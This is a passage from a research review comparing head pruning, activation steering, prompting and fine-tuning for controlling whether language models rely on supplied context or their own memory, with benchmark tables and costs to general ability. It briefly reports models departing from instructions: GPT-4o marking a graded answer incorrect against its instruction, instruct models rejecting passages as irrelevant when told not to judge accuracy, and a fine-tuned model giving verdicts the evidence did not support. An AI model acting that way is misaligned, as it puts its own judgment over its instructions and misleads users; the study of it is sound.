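| Fine-tuning | 75 | 84 | 59 | 53 | 30 | 81 | 10 |
| PH3 towards context | 85 | 50 | 59 | 52 | 21 | 77 | 38 |
| PH3 towards memory | 31 | 84 | 50 | 43 | 23 | 61 | 29 |
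| COIECD | 41 | 83 | 60 | 52 | 26 | 77 | 30 |
| ACD | 15 | 93 | 56 | 48 | 40 | 72 | 27 |

Prompting, PH3 and fine-tuning all greatly raise the score on CounterFact's false sentences, but they change it by at most 2 points on NQ's longer passages. Hagström and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic datasets inflate the apparent benefit of these methods.

They also write that prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 all bring models close to a perfect score on CounterFact conflicts. Prompting did, reaching 93 to 100% on all 11 models, but the other two fell well short on some models. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47% and the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 18%. With PH3, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 42.5%.

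Differences between the datasets' prompts explain part of the contrast. The standard prompt for CounterFact contained no instructions or worked examples, while those for NQ and DRUID had both, so the CounterFact prompt had an obvious weakness that a method could make up for. Hagström and colleagues suggest that some methods may help only when the prompt is poor.

Conflicting passages also lower these six models' scores less on NQ than on CounterFact. On NQ, the models score 60% on gold passages, where nothing contradicts the answer, and 53% on conflicting ones. On CounterFact, the equivalent drop is from 99% to 50%. Most of their failures on NQ must therefore come from trouble finding or stating the answer, which no method for choosing between context and memory is designed to fix. Conflict affects the larger models more on NQ. GPT-4.1 scores 84% on gold passages and 54% on conflicting ones,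 but its best prompt lowered both scores.

PH3 towards context clearly hurts performance when the passage is irrelevant. On CounterFact, it lowered the average score on irrelevant sentences from 84% to 50%, and the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 79% to 17%. The pruned model relies more on any passage, relevant or not. Prompting can have the same effect. The best prompt for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B raised its score on conflicts from 26% to 99% but lowered its score on irrelevant sentences from 85% to 35%.

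Fine-tuning avoided this trade-off on CounterFact, where it raised the score on conflicts by 25 points without lowering the score on irrelevant sentences. It is also the only one of these techniques that trains a model on both conflicting and irrelevant passages. This result supports the reasoning behind KAFT's mixture of training contexts, and it comes from much newer models tested on datasets that were not in the training data.

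### Fine-tuning helps base models more than instruct models

Qwen's base and instruct models responded differently to fine-tuning, which the averages don't show. On NQ, fine-tuning raised the total score, averaged over the three kinds of passage, in all three base models and lowered it in all three instruct models.

| Total BCU on NQ (%) | Base: unmodified | Fine-tuned | Instruct: unmodified | Fine-tuned |
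|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.8 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 | 62.4 | 57.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.2 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 59.5 |

The fine-tuned 7B base model slightly outscores the unmodified 32B base model. About two-thirds of its 8-point gain from fine-tuning comes from irrelevant passages, on which its score rose from 25% to 42%, so the gain is mostly in robustness. Most users start from an instruct model, and for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, the same training was a net loss on NQ. Its score rose from 31% to 48% on irrelevant passages but fell from 76% to 60% on gold passages.

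On DRUID's conflicting passages, fine-tuning lowered the score in six of the eight models. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 57% to 13%. However, that model's accuracy in the same paper, measured by agreement with the fact-checkers' verdict, rose from 28% to 65% on these passages. After fine-tuning, the model stopped answering "None" and instead gave verdicts that the evidence did not establish.

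This may suit a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true, but it would mislead one who asked what the evidence shows. The model also doesn't need much knowledge to become more accurate on these items, because about three-quarters of the claims are false and always answering "False" would be right that often.

### Does pruning the same heads have the same effect on another task?

Hagström and colleagues did not carry a fixed set of heads from one dataset to another, but their appendix lists the heads that tuning selected each time, and the lists say something about transfer. The clearest case is the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

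- **CounterFact.** To favor the context, the tuned version of PH3 prunes eight heads. The score on conflicts rises from 53% to 99%.
- **NQ.** To favor the context, it prunes six of those eight heads. The score on conflicts hardly changes (41.1% to 40.9%).
- **DRUID.** Pruning the same six heads is now the best setting for favoring *memory*. The score on conflicting evidence falls from 12% to 1%. To favor the context on DRUID, PH3 prunes ten other heads, all of which path patching had classed as context heads.

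Someone who tuned PH3 on false sentences about capitals (four-fifths of CounterFact) and then used it for fact-checking could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect. The DRUID result reflects the form of the task. "None" is not a word to copy from the evidence, so a head that promotes copying could easily interfere with that answer. Some of the choices may also be due to chance, since there were 198 validation examples per dataset. Still, these lists are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has one group of heads whose removal increases context reliance everywhere.

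The tuning rule also explains why PH3 had so little effect on NQ. The rule weights irrelevant and conflicting passages equally, so gains from strong pruning on one kind are offset by losses on the other. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the rule led to pruning only one head for NQ, compared with seven for CounterFact.

PH3's 8-point average gain on conflicting evidence in DRUID comes almost entirely from two base models. The score rose from 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 40% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fell slightly in three of the other four models. These two base models also became less reliable on gold evidence.

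### The best combinations of model and method

A user who can choose both a model and a method may care more about the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness than about the average score. Hagström and colleagues define faithfulness as the mean of the scores on gold and conflicting passages, and robustness as the score on irrelevant ones. They list the Pareto-optimal pairs of model and method, those that no other pair beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

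On NQ, Qwen2.5-32B with fine-tuning is the most faithful, scoring 74.22 on faithfulness and 46.28 on robustness. Two versions of Qwen2.5-32B with ACD, the contrastive method that weights each source by the model's certainty, score 66 to 68 on faithfulness and about 57 on robustness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the multi-agent method is the most robust, at 73.32, but scores only 59.14 on faithfulness.

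On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-32B with a good prompt scores 100 for faithfulness and 80.67 for robustness. Pythia with a good prompt scores 99.82 and 86.07, so a large model has little advantage on this dataset.

PH3 isn't part of any optimal pair of model and method. On NQ, this is partly because three of the four optimal pairs use 32B models, on which PH3 was not run. The comparison is fairer on CounterFact, where most of the optimal pairs use small models.

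The list also leaves out the models behind online services. On NQ, GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent method scores 63.9 for faithfulness and 76.0 for robustness, both higher than the 7B model's scores with the same method. The list covers only the best pairs among the open-weight models that Hagström and colleagues tested, so it doesn't establish a limit on what is possible.

### The same training can help on one dataset and hurt on another

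Instruction tuning has opposite effects on CUB's two kinds of conflict. Across the Qwen models without any added technique, instruction tuning correlates at −0.36 with the score on CounterFact's conflicting sentences and at +0.40 with the score on DRUID's conflicting evidence. At 32 billion parameters, the base model follows CounterFact's false sentence 78% of the time and the instruct model 5%. On DRUID, the base model follows the conflicting evidence 20% of the time and the instruct model 43%.

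Hagström and colleagues suggest that instruct models are more critical of unreliable statements, which hurts their performance on CounterFact, and better at answering "None" when evidence is insufficient, which helps them on DRUID. The CounterFact result agrees with Pandere and colleagues' finding that instruct models often reject a bare false claim. A single benchmark can therefore make instruction tuning look harmful or helpful, depending on the kind of conflicts it contains.

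Strong memory also has mixed effects. The more confident an unmodified model is in its answer without a passage, the better it keeps that answer when given an irrelevant NQ passage (correlation 0.37), but the less it follows a false CounterFact sentence (correlation −0.44).

### The right amount of reliance depends on the task

CUB assumes that a model should follow any relevant passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, dropped that assumption and varied the task while keeping the underlying facts the same. They took questions for which different sources support different answers, and found out which answer each model believed. The model then saw a passage that agreed with its belief or one that contradicted it, and had to do one of five things:

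- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage only
- answer from its own knowledge only
- combine the passage with its own knowledge and report both answers
- report the answers in two passages that disagree

A plausible contradiction made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. On the other tasks, it generally lowered scores, whichever source the model was supposed to use. The table shows this for the two tasks that call for a single source. In the columns marked "explained", a language model had expanded the contradicting passage to explain why the passage's answer is right.

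| Exact match (%) | Passage only: agrees | Contradicts | Explained | Own knowledge only: agrees | Contradicts | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

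Explaining the contradiction helped four of the five models answer from the passage but made all five worse at answering from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15 points on the first task and lost 22 on the second. An intervention that increases context reliance on every prompt would probably produce the same pattern, although Sun and colleagues tested only passages and prompts, not pruning, steering or training.

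When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage instead of explaining it, until it was about as long as the explained version, models improved at answering from the passage and lost less on questions about their own knowledge than they did with the explained version.

The problem persisted at larger scale. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, scored 89.2% on the own-knowledge task when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contradictory claim, and 71.8% when the contradictory claim was implausible. Deferring to the passage went against the instruction in the prompt to ignore it, although some of this deference may be sensible, because both answers have real sources and the model's own answer isn't necessarily the better one.

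Grading is another task in which a model must put the supplied text ahead of what it has learned. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark free-text answers against a reference answer that sometimes contradicted its learned knowledge. In one example, the passage recommends treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, and the response repeats this advice and agrees with the reference answer that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o was instructed to judge only agreement with the reference, but it marked the response incorrect because the advice is dangerous. Over 50 examples, its agreement with human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the annotators themselves. A model adjusted to rely more on its learned knowledge would presumably grade less well.

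### One instruction can reverse the answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how far an instruction alone can shift a model between relying on a document and relying on its own knowledge. Five recent models answered 100 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each paired with a false sentence as the document. Each question and its false sentence were given under two prompts. One told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

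| Answers that follow the false sentence (%) | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 70.8 |

The three closed commercial models switched almost completely, while the two open-weight models switched only in part. This was one small experiment by an independent researcher, and each document was a single false sentence. GPT-5.5's result doesn't contradict the 33.7% that Sun and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, because their passages were longer and more plausible, and the models and questions differ.

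Results also depended on when the false sentence appeared in the conversation. In a separate test on 450 questions with no instruction about sources, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time when it came with the question. When a "new source" instead contradicted an answer the model had already given, the rate fell to 84%, and DeepSeek V3's rate fell to 53%. In this second setting, models' answers also changed less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. An intervention tuned on single questions may therefore be too strong or too weak in a longer conversation.

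### What can a fixed setting achieve?

These results put a limit on any setting that pushes every prompt the same way. Suppose a share *s* of requests calls for the context's answer and the rest call for the memory answer, and a model gives the context's answer with probability *r* whatever the request. If it gives no third kind of answer, the share of requests it gets right is

*s* *r* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

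If half of the requests call for the context (*s* = 0.5), a fixed policy satisfies 50% of users for every value of *r*. Pruning more heads or training longer would change which users are satisfied, but not how many. If 80% of requests call for the context, the best fixed policy is to always follow it, which satisfies 80%.

A model that responds to the request can do better. If it follows the context with probability *r*₁ when it should and *r*₀ when it shouldn't, the share becomes

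*s* *r*₁ + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*₀).

With the rates Jeripity Venkata reports and an even mix, this gives about 97% for GPT-5.5 and 65% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-5.5 already followed the document every time it was told to, so a constant push towards context could only have made it worse on this test. For DeepSeek V3, the useful change would be to lower *r*₀ from 71% without changing *r*₁.

Whether a model's reliance on context stays fixed depends more on how people use a method than on the method itself. An operator can switch pruning or steering on for one prompt and off for the next, and Minder and colleagues could make a model follow or ignore the context by setting one value. A LoRA correction can be kept separate from the original weights, so a system can also leave it out when it isn't wanted. Training can also teach the model when to use the context, as KAFT does by training it to use relevant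 passages and ignore irrelevant ones. Ordinary Context-DPO doesn't teach this distinction, because every training example rewards the answer given in the context.

All of the switchable methods need a way to decide which setting a prompt needs. If the user states it, the instruction alone may be enough. Inferring it from the passage can be hard, as the multi-agent results on CUB indicate. When Hagström and colleagues asked six models whether a passage was relevant, the models recognized nearly all of CounterFact's unrelated sentences as irrelevant. On NQ, where the irrelevant passage comes from the same Wikipedia page as the answer, they recognized between 26% and 59% of the irrelevant passages. The true figures may be a little better, since up to 14% of these passages appear to reveal the answer.

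The models also made the opposite mistake of rejecting relevant context. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 11% of CounterFact's false sentences as relevant. In a typical response, a model labelled the context irrelevant because it judged the fact to be wrong, although the prompt included an instruction not to judge accuracy. A detector of this kind would also discard a genuine update that the model judged to be wrong.

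### Evidence from steering in general

Research on steering for other purposes is also relevant, though less directly. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering a model to include a chosen concept in its responses. A central result, stated in its subtitle, is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, the networks SpARE relies on.

With the better feature selection from *Steering LLMs?*, sparse autoencoders still trailed prompting but came close to the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning. On this evidence, fine-tuning has at most a small lead over well-chosen features. But this selection method needs annotated examples, so sparse autoencoders lose part of their practical advantage over fine-tuning.

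The evidence applies only partly to context reliance. Concept steering aims to put a concept in every response, so it has no equivalent of an irrelevant passage that the model should ignore. CUB does test whether models ignore such passages, and its results agree with AxBench on one point. Prompting needed the fewest resources to tune and use, and across the six shared models it matched or beat the unmodified model in five of the seven columns. However, its largest gain came on the dataset with the weakest standard prompt.

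### Evidence on four kinds of transfer

"Transfer" means several different things in these experiments, and a method can succeed at one and fail at another. The table separates them. A matched comparison would set up an intervention and fine-tune a model on the same data, then test both without further changes on the same new material.

| Transfer to new | Component interventions | Context-faithful fine-tuning | Matched comparison |
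|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | Uneven: heads that PH3 chose on capitals worked less well on some other relations | No separate test for KAFT, Context-DPO or CANOE | Not found |
| Formats | PH3 was weaker on persuasive paragraphs; ContextFocus's vector carried over from NQ-Swap to ConFiQA | Context-DPO carried over to substituted entities, but made Llama-3-8B worse at multiple choice | Not found: Context-DPO trained on ConFiQA, ContextFocus did not |
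| Tasks | With heads retuned for each dataset, PH3 helped on CounterFact, barely on NQ, and in some models on DRUID | With one set of weights, base Qwen models improved on NQ, but most models did worse on DRUID's conflicting evidence | Partial: Hagström and colleagues retuned PH3 but not the fine-tuned models |
| Models | A steering direction from a fine-tuned Llama worked in some related models | Each model needs its own training run | Not found |

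## Which approach costs a model less of its general ability?

A method that makes a model follow its context more often can harm it in three ways. The model may lose parametric knowledge and so answer fewer questions correctly when it has no passage. It may get worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. Its text may also become less fluent, even if the facts in it are right.

Researchers measure the first cost with closed-book questions, which come without a context. For the second they often use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* tokens in a text, its perplexity on that text is

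exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but a model that repeats itself can also get a low perplexity on its own output, because repeated words are easy to predict.

### Does it help that an intervention can be switched off?

An operator can switch off pruning, steering or a separate LoRA correction for requests that don't need it, so those requests get exactly the original model. Other fine-tuning affects every request, including those that don't involve a passage.

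If an intervention lowers accuracy by *d* points while it is active, and a share *s* of requests use it, the average loss is *s* × *d*. For example, if it lowers accuracy by 6 points and 20% of requests use it, the average loss is 1.2 points, which is less than the loss from fine-tuning that lowers accuracy by 2 points on all requests. But accuracy is still 6 points lower on the requests that use the intervention, and if more than a third of requests use it, the fine-tuned model has the lower average loss.

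Steering can be removed, but it can still reduce a model's general ability while it is active. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers a token only if its internal state falls on the wrong side of a boundary. When the method steered Llama-3.3-70B for honesty, neutral text also fell on the wrong side, so the method changed inputs that needed no correction, and the MMLU score dropped by 16 points. Steering the same model for compassion left its abilities largely intact.

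### What does a model lose when it trains with context?

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. One version was trained with relevant passages placed next to the sentences they support, and the other without any passages. The table compares the two versions on test questions that came with a passage. Of the 11 datasets, only NQ Conflict consists of knowledge conflicts.

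| Score with a passage (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets, trained without context | 52.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Average of 11 datasets, trained with context | 59.2 | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| NQ Conflict, trained without context | 54.1 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| NQ Conflict, trained with context | 75.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |

Training with context added 5.5 points on average and 12 to 21 points on the conflicts. But on questions without a passage, the version trained with context did worse than the version trained without it. Lee and colleagues show this drop in a chart but don't give its size.

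Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable loss on unrelated tasks. Across seven benchmarks of common sense, science and text prediction, it averaged 68.4% after training with context and 68.2% after training without it, and the two scores on each benchmark differed by at most a point. None of the seven tests mathematics or long pieces of writing.

Both versions were instruction-tuned, and the comparison doesn't include the base model, so the closed-book gap could mean either that training with context erased knowledge or that training without context taught the model more new facts. A further experiment by Lee and colleagues favors the second explanation. When they repeated the training with false answers, the version trained without passages memorized more of the false answers and forgot more of what it had known before than the version trained with passages. This fits the KAFT result, in which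 training on false passages taught PaLM 540B almost none of the false facts.

The balance also depends on which text the training loss covers. Lee and colleagues normally computed the loss on the response alone. When they also computed it on the passages, which rewards memorizing them, the model did at least as well on closed-book questions, but its average score when given a passage fell from 61.5% to 55.9%.

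### Two ways to keep both abilities

Lee and colleagues first mixed the two kinds of example in one training set, which is common practice. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share with context from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Raising that share generally improved scores with context and slightly lowered scores without it, and an even split gave the best balance.

The second approach keeps both versions and routes requests that include a passage to the version trained with context, and all other requests to the other version. On nine datasets, each tested with and without passages, routing scored 56.7% and the best mixed model scored 55.6%. The difference is small, and routing with two full models takes twice the storage.

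With LoRA, routing needs only one base model and two small corrections. Routing averaged 54.5%, compared with 53.0% for a single correction trained on both datasets and 52.9% for the version trained with context. Routing differs from the version trained with context only on questions without a passage, so the 1.6-point difference implies a gap of about 3 points on those questions, if the averages weight questions with and without a passage equally. This estimate is rough, because the same arithmetic implies a gain of 8.6 points with a passage, while the scores for the individual datasets give 2.7.

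The routing rule also treats every passage as worth following. Lee and colleagues assume that the context is reliable and relevant, so their results don't show what the system would do with an irrelevant passage.

### Training for faithfulness can weaken instruction following

In an earlier study, *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a larger loss of ability on other tasks. They trained models in two stages and measured how the second stage affected the skill learned in the first. They scored instruction following with GPT-4's ratings of open-ended responses. For faithfulness, they checked whether a short answer appears word for word in the passage, or whether the passage supports the sentences of a longer one.

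After LLaMA-7B was trained on question answering and summarization, further training on general instructions raised its instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness in summaries and longer answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer responses were less faithful, but faithfulness also fell in short ones.

In the other direction, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained on conversations, and trained it on the tasks with passages. It became much more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 38%, partly because its responses became shorter. On a sample from one of the test sets, the score fell by 37% overall and by 22% among responses that stayed about the same length.

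To repair this, Wu and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of the two kinds of data, then added a method called RESET. The trained model writes several responses to each of a few thousand training prompts, at different randomness settings. Automatic judges score the responses for accuracy on the task and for either faithfulness or instruction following, and the model then trains briefly on the best response to each prompt.

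| Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness: summaries and longer answers | Faithfulness: short answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with passages only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data, then RESET on fewer, better examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing alone raised instruction following from 0.49 to 0.75, recovering most of what had been lost, with almost no loss of faithfulness. RESET raised instruction following by only another 0.01 or 0.02, and its main benefit was greater faithfulness. Some of this benefit may be specific to the faithfulness measures, since the same ones were used to select the training responses and to grade the final model.

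Wu and colleagues removed every example with a context from their instruction data, so their two training stages differed more than they would in ordinary training. The models are from 2023, and none of the tests uses a context that contradicts what the model memorized. The loss may be larger or smaller in current models, but the experiment shows that training on a narrow set of passage tasks can damage a model's other skills, and that adding general data prevents most of the damage.

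### Where an intervention acts affects how much it damages

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, compared steering a model at different places inside it. In their conflict test, a "hallucination" is an answer from memory that contradicts the passage, such as 46 when the passage states that human cells have 2 chromosomes. They kept only questions for which Llama-2-7B gave the memory answer in at least four of five attempts without the passage.

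They then computed the average difference between the model's activations when it favored the answer in the context and when it favored the answer from memory. They added this vector at one of four kinds of site. Static steering changed the same sites on every prompt. Dynamic steering used a classifier for each site and changed the site only when its classifier predicted an answer from memory.

The table gives three measures for this test. "Prefers context" is how often the model ranks the context's answer at least as high as the memory answer. "Writes it" is how often the context's answer appears in the first 20 tokens of the response. Perplexity is calculated on 100 Wikipedia articles.

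| Llama-2-7B | Static: prefers context (%) | Writes it (%) | Perplexity | Dynamic: prefers context (%) | Writes it (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0 | 8.3 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| Attention blocks | 65.3 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 65.0 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Single heads | 50.9 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 66.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 51.1 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 54.5 | 10.1 | 29.5 |
| Residual stream | 81.3 | 0.5 | 2,465 | 59.3 | 13.9 | 59.3 |

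Static steering of the residual stream did best on the first measure and worst on the other two. The steered model ranked the context's answer higher in 81% of cases but almost never wrote it, because it could no longer produce normal text. Researchers who measured only the ranking would have judged this the best intervention.

Steering the attention blocks gave the best results overall and raised perplexity slightly, but the model still wrote the context's answer less than a quarter of the time. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar ranking for reducing a model's tendency to give in when a user challenges its answer. Steering attention heads reduced this tendency more than steering feed-forward blocks or the residual stream.

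Dynamic steering, which intervenes only when a classifier detects a need for it, does not always harm a model's general ability less than constant steering. Simhi and colleagues recommend it for the residual stream, where it did far less damage. At the other three sites it raised perplexity in the conflict test, probably because the classifiers, which were trained on questions, also reacted to ordinary Wikipedia text.

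The residual stream may still be a suitable place to steer despite these results, because the table uses one steering strength for all sites, and the same strength can disturb the model much more at one site than at another. ContextFocus, SpARE and the direction that Minder and colleagues found all act on the residual stream and still produce usable answers. In a second test by Simhi and colleagues, which used misleading examples instead of a passage to draw the model away from correct answers it could otherwise give, dynamic steering of the residual stream worked best and left perplexity almost unchanged at 8.5.

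### Do steered models keep their other skills?

The most complete measurements come from Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They used NQ-Swap to steer four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards the context, then tested all three kinds of cost. Their five methods find the steering direction in different ways:

- **Mean difference** subtracts average activations, as in earlier steering methods.
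- **Linear probe** uses the direction that best separates good and bad examples.
- **Trained vector** adjusts the vector until the desired answers become likely.
- **ReFT-r1** combines the aims of the probe and the trained vector.
- **Partial orthogonalization** finds a direction for the unwanted behavior, removes the part it shares with a behavior worth keeping, and deletes what is left from the activations.

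The training examples included questions without a passage, paired with the original answers, so that the model would still be able to answer from memory. The table adds the published changes to the unsteered scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Context answers (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Closed-book (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 35 | 55 | 45 | 49 | 3.8 |
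| Mean difference | 52 | 62 | 45 | 48 | 3.3 |
| Linear probe | 52 | 56 | 45 | 48 | 3.9 |
| Trained vector | 57 | 28 | 28 | 52 | 7.6 |
| ReFT-r1 | 57 | 53 | 48 | 43 | 4.1 |
| Partial orthogonalization | 55 | 52 | 47 | 46 | 4.4 |

Four of the five methods raised context reliance by 17 to 22 points and changed MMLU and GSM8K scores little, except that the mean difference raised MMLU by 7 points. The trained vector raised context reliance by as much but halved the MMLU score and doubled the perplexity. ReFT-r1 matched that increase in context reliance with no clear loss on either benchmark, although closed-book accuracy fell by 6 points. Methods in the same family can therefore raise context reliance equally but differ widely in how much general ability the model loses.

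Benchmark scores, perplexity and closed-book accuracy also don't always worsen together. In Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT-r1 changed MMLU by 1 point and GSM8K by 3, but perplexity rose from 3.8 to almost 15. A multiple-choice exam would not reveal this, because the model only has to pick an option. In Llama, the trained vector sharply lowered the benchmark scores but did not lower closed-book accuracy.

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves general ability and closed-book accuracy, and that it consistently does damage only on distractor passages, where accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. The tests of general ability and closed-book accuracy were fairly small, with 500 questions each. If steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/500), or about 1.4 points, so a true loss of 2 points would usually go undetected.

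Steering too strongly can harm a model even if the direction is good. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering for other behaviors usually had a negligible effect on MMLU at moderate strength but caused larger losses at high strength. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. The text stayed fluent at the best settings, but stronger steering made it less fluent and sharply reduced performance on factual tasks. With ContextFocus, doubling the usual multiplier made the model repeat itself.

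Head pruning is the approach least tested for its effect on general ability. Jin and colleagues did not check how PH3 affects other abilities, and there appear to be no MMLU, GSM8K or perplexity scores for models with pruned heads. The closest result is for pruning in the opposite direction, to make a model rely more on its memory. Li and colleagues found that this lowered Gemma-2B's closed-book recall by 17 points.

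### How close are the existing comparisons?

We found no study that compares how component interventions and fine-tuning affect the same model's general ability when both increase its reliance on context by the same amount. Goyal and Daumé did not include a fine-tuned model, and Lee and colleagues did not include a component intervention.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested nine methods, including PH3, JuICE, SpARE and ContextFocus, on the same four models, but their main comparison measures only which source the model used, not its general ability. On NQ-Swap with Qwen3-8B, ContextFocus raised the share of context answers by 5.6 points, PH3 by 14.8 and the paper's own steering direction by 19.3. If ContextFocus turned out to do the least damage, that might only be because it had changed the model least, so damage needs to be compared at equal gains.

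They also report that their direction, computed from simple factual conflicts, made models better at following explicit rules. This is encouraging compared with Wu and colleagues' finding that models followed instructions less well after training, but the two studies used different models and tests.

Lee and colleagues' appendix compares training with contrastive decoding under nearly matched conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, trained without context, scored 60.7% on NQ Conflict. Contrastive decoding with AdaCAD raised this to 70.7%, while training with context instead raised it to 72.3%. The average on the other ten datasets rose from 57.4% to 57.7% with AdaCAD and to 60.4% with context training. So for a similar gain on conflicts, training improved other reading tasks more. The result depends on the model, however. In Llama 2, AdaCAD lowered the NQ Conflict score from 54.1% to 35.9%.

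All of these datasets supply a passage. On closed-book questions, which have no passage, contrastive decoding has a clear advantage over training. Its two runs are then identical, so the correction disappears and the model answers as it normally would.

*Abstract Activation Spaces* compares steering and fine-tuning on logic problems, using the same models, and the two methods work almost equally well. On English problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 98.3% with steering and 98.8% after supervised fine-tuning, on a measure that penalizes judging an argument by its conclusion. A similar comparison for context reliance would need to measure the side effects of both methods.

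### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would use several base and instruct models and give every method the same examples. The methods would include head pruning, steering, LoRA, training all the weights and training only a few heads. The examples should include questions with relevant, counterfactual and irrelevant passages, and questions with no passage.

Researchers would also need to test each method at a range of strengths, by varying the number of pruned heads, the steering multiplier, the length of training, or a constant that scales the LoRA correction. At each strength, they would measure context reliance on new conflicts and plot it against each of the three side effects. They could then compare the methods at the same level of context reliance, say 70%, instead of at their default settings.

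Suppose steering at its default strength raises a model's context reliance from 50% to 60% and lowers its MMLU score by 1 point, while fine-tuning raises reliance to 70% and lowers the score by 3 points. If steering needs twice the strength to reach 70% and then lowers the score by 5 points, fine-tuning is the better choice for anyone who needs that much reliance.

The tests should cover mathematics, general instructions, long responses and closed-book questions that the original model answered correctly, as well as perplexity on human-written text. Each test needs about 2,000 questions to detect a 2-point loss about four times in five, again assuming that 10% of answers change between right and wrong. Two controls would help to explain any loss. Training on the same questions without passages would show how much damage comes from further training of any kind, and steering by an equal amount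 in a random direction would show how much comes from disturbing the activations.

If a method can be switched on and off, researchers should test it twice, once left on for every request and once with a detector controlling when it is active. The first test measures how much general ability the model loses for a user who needs the method, and the second includes the effect of the detector's mistakes.
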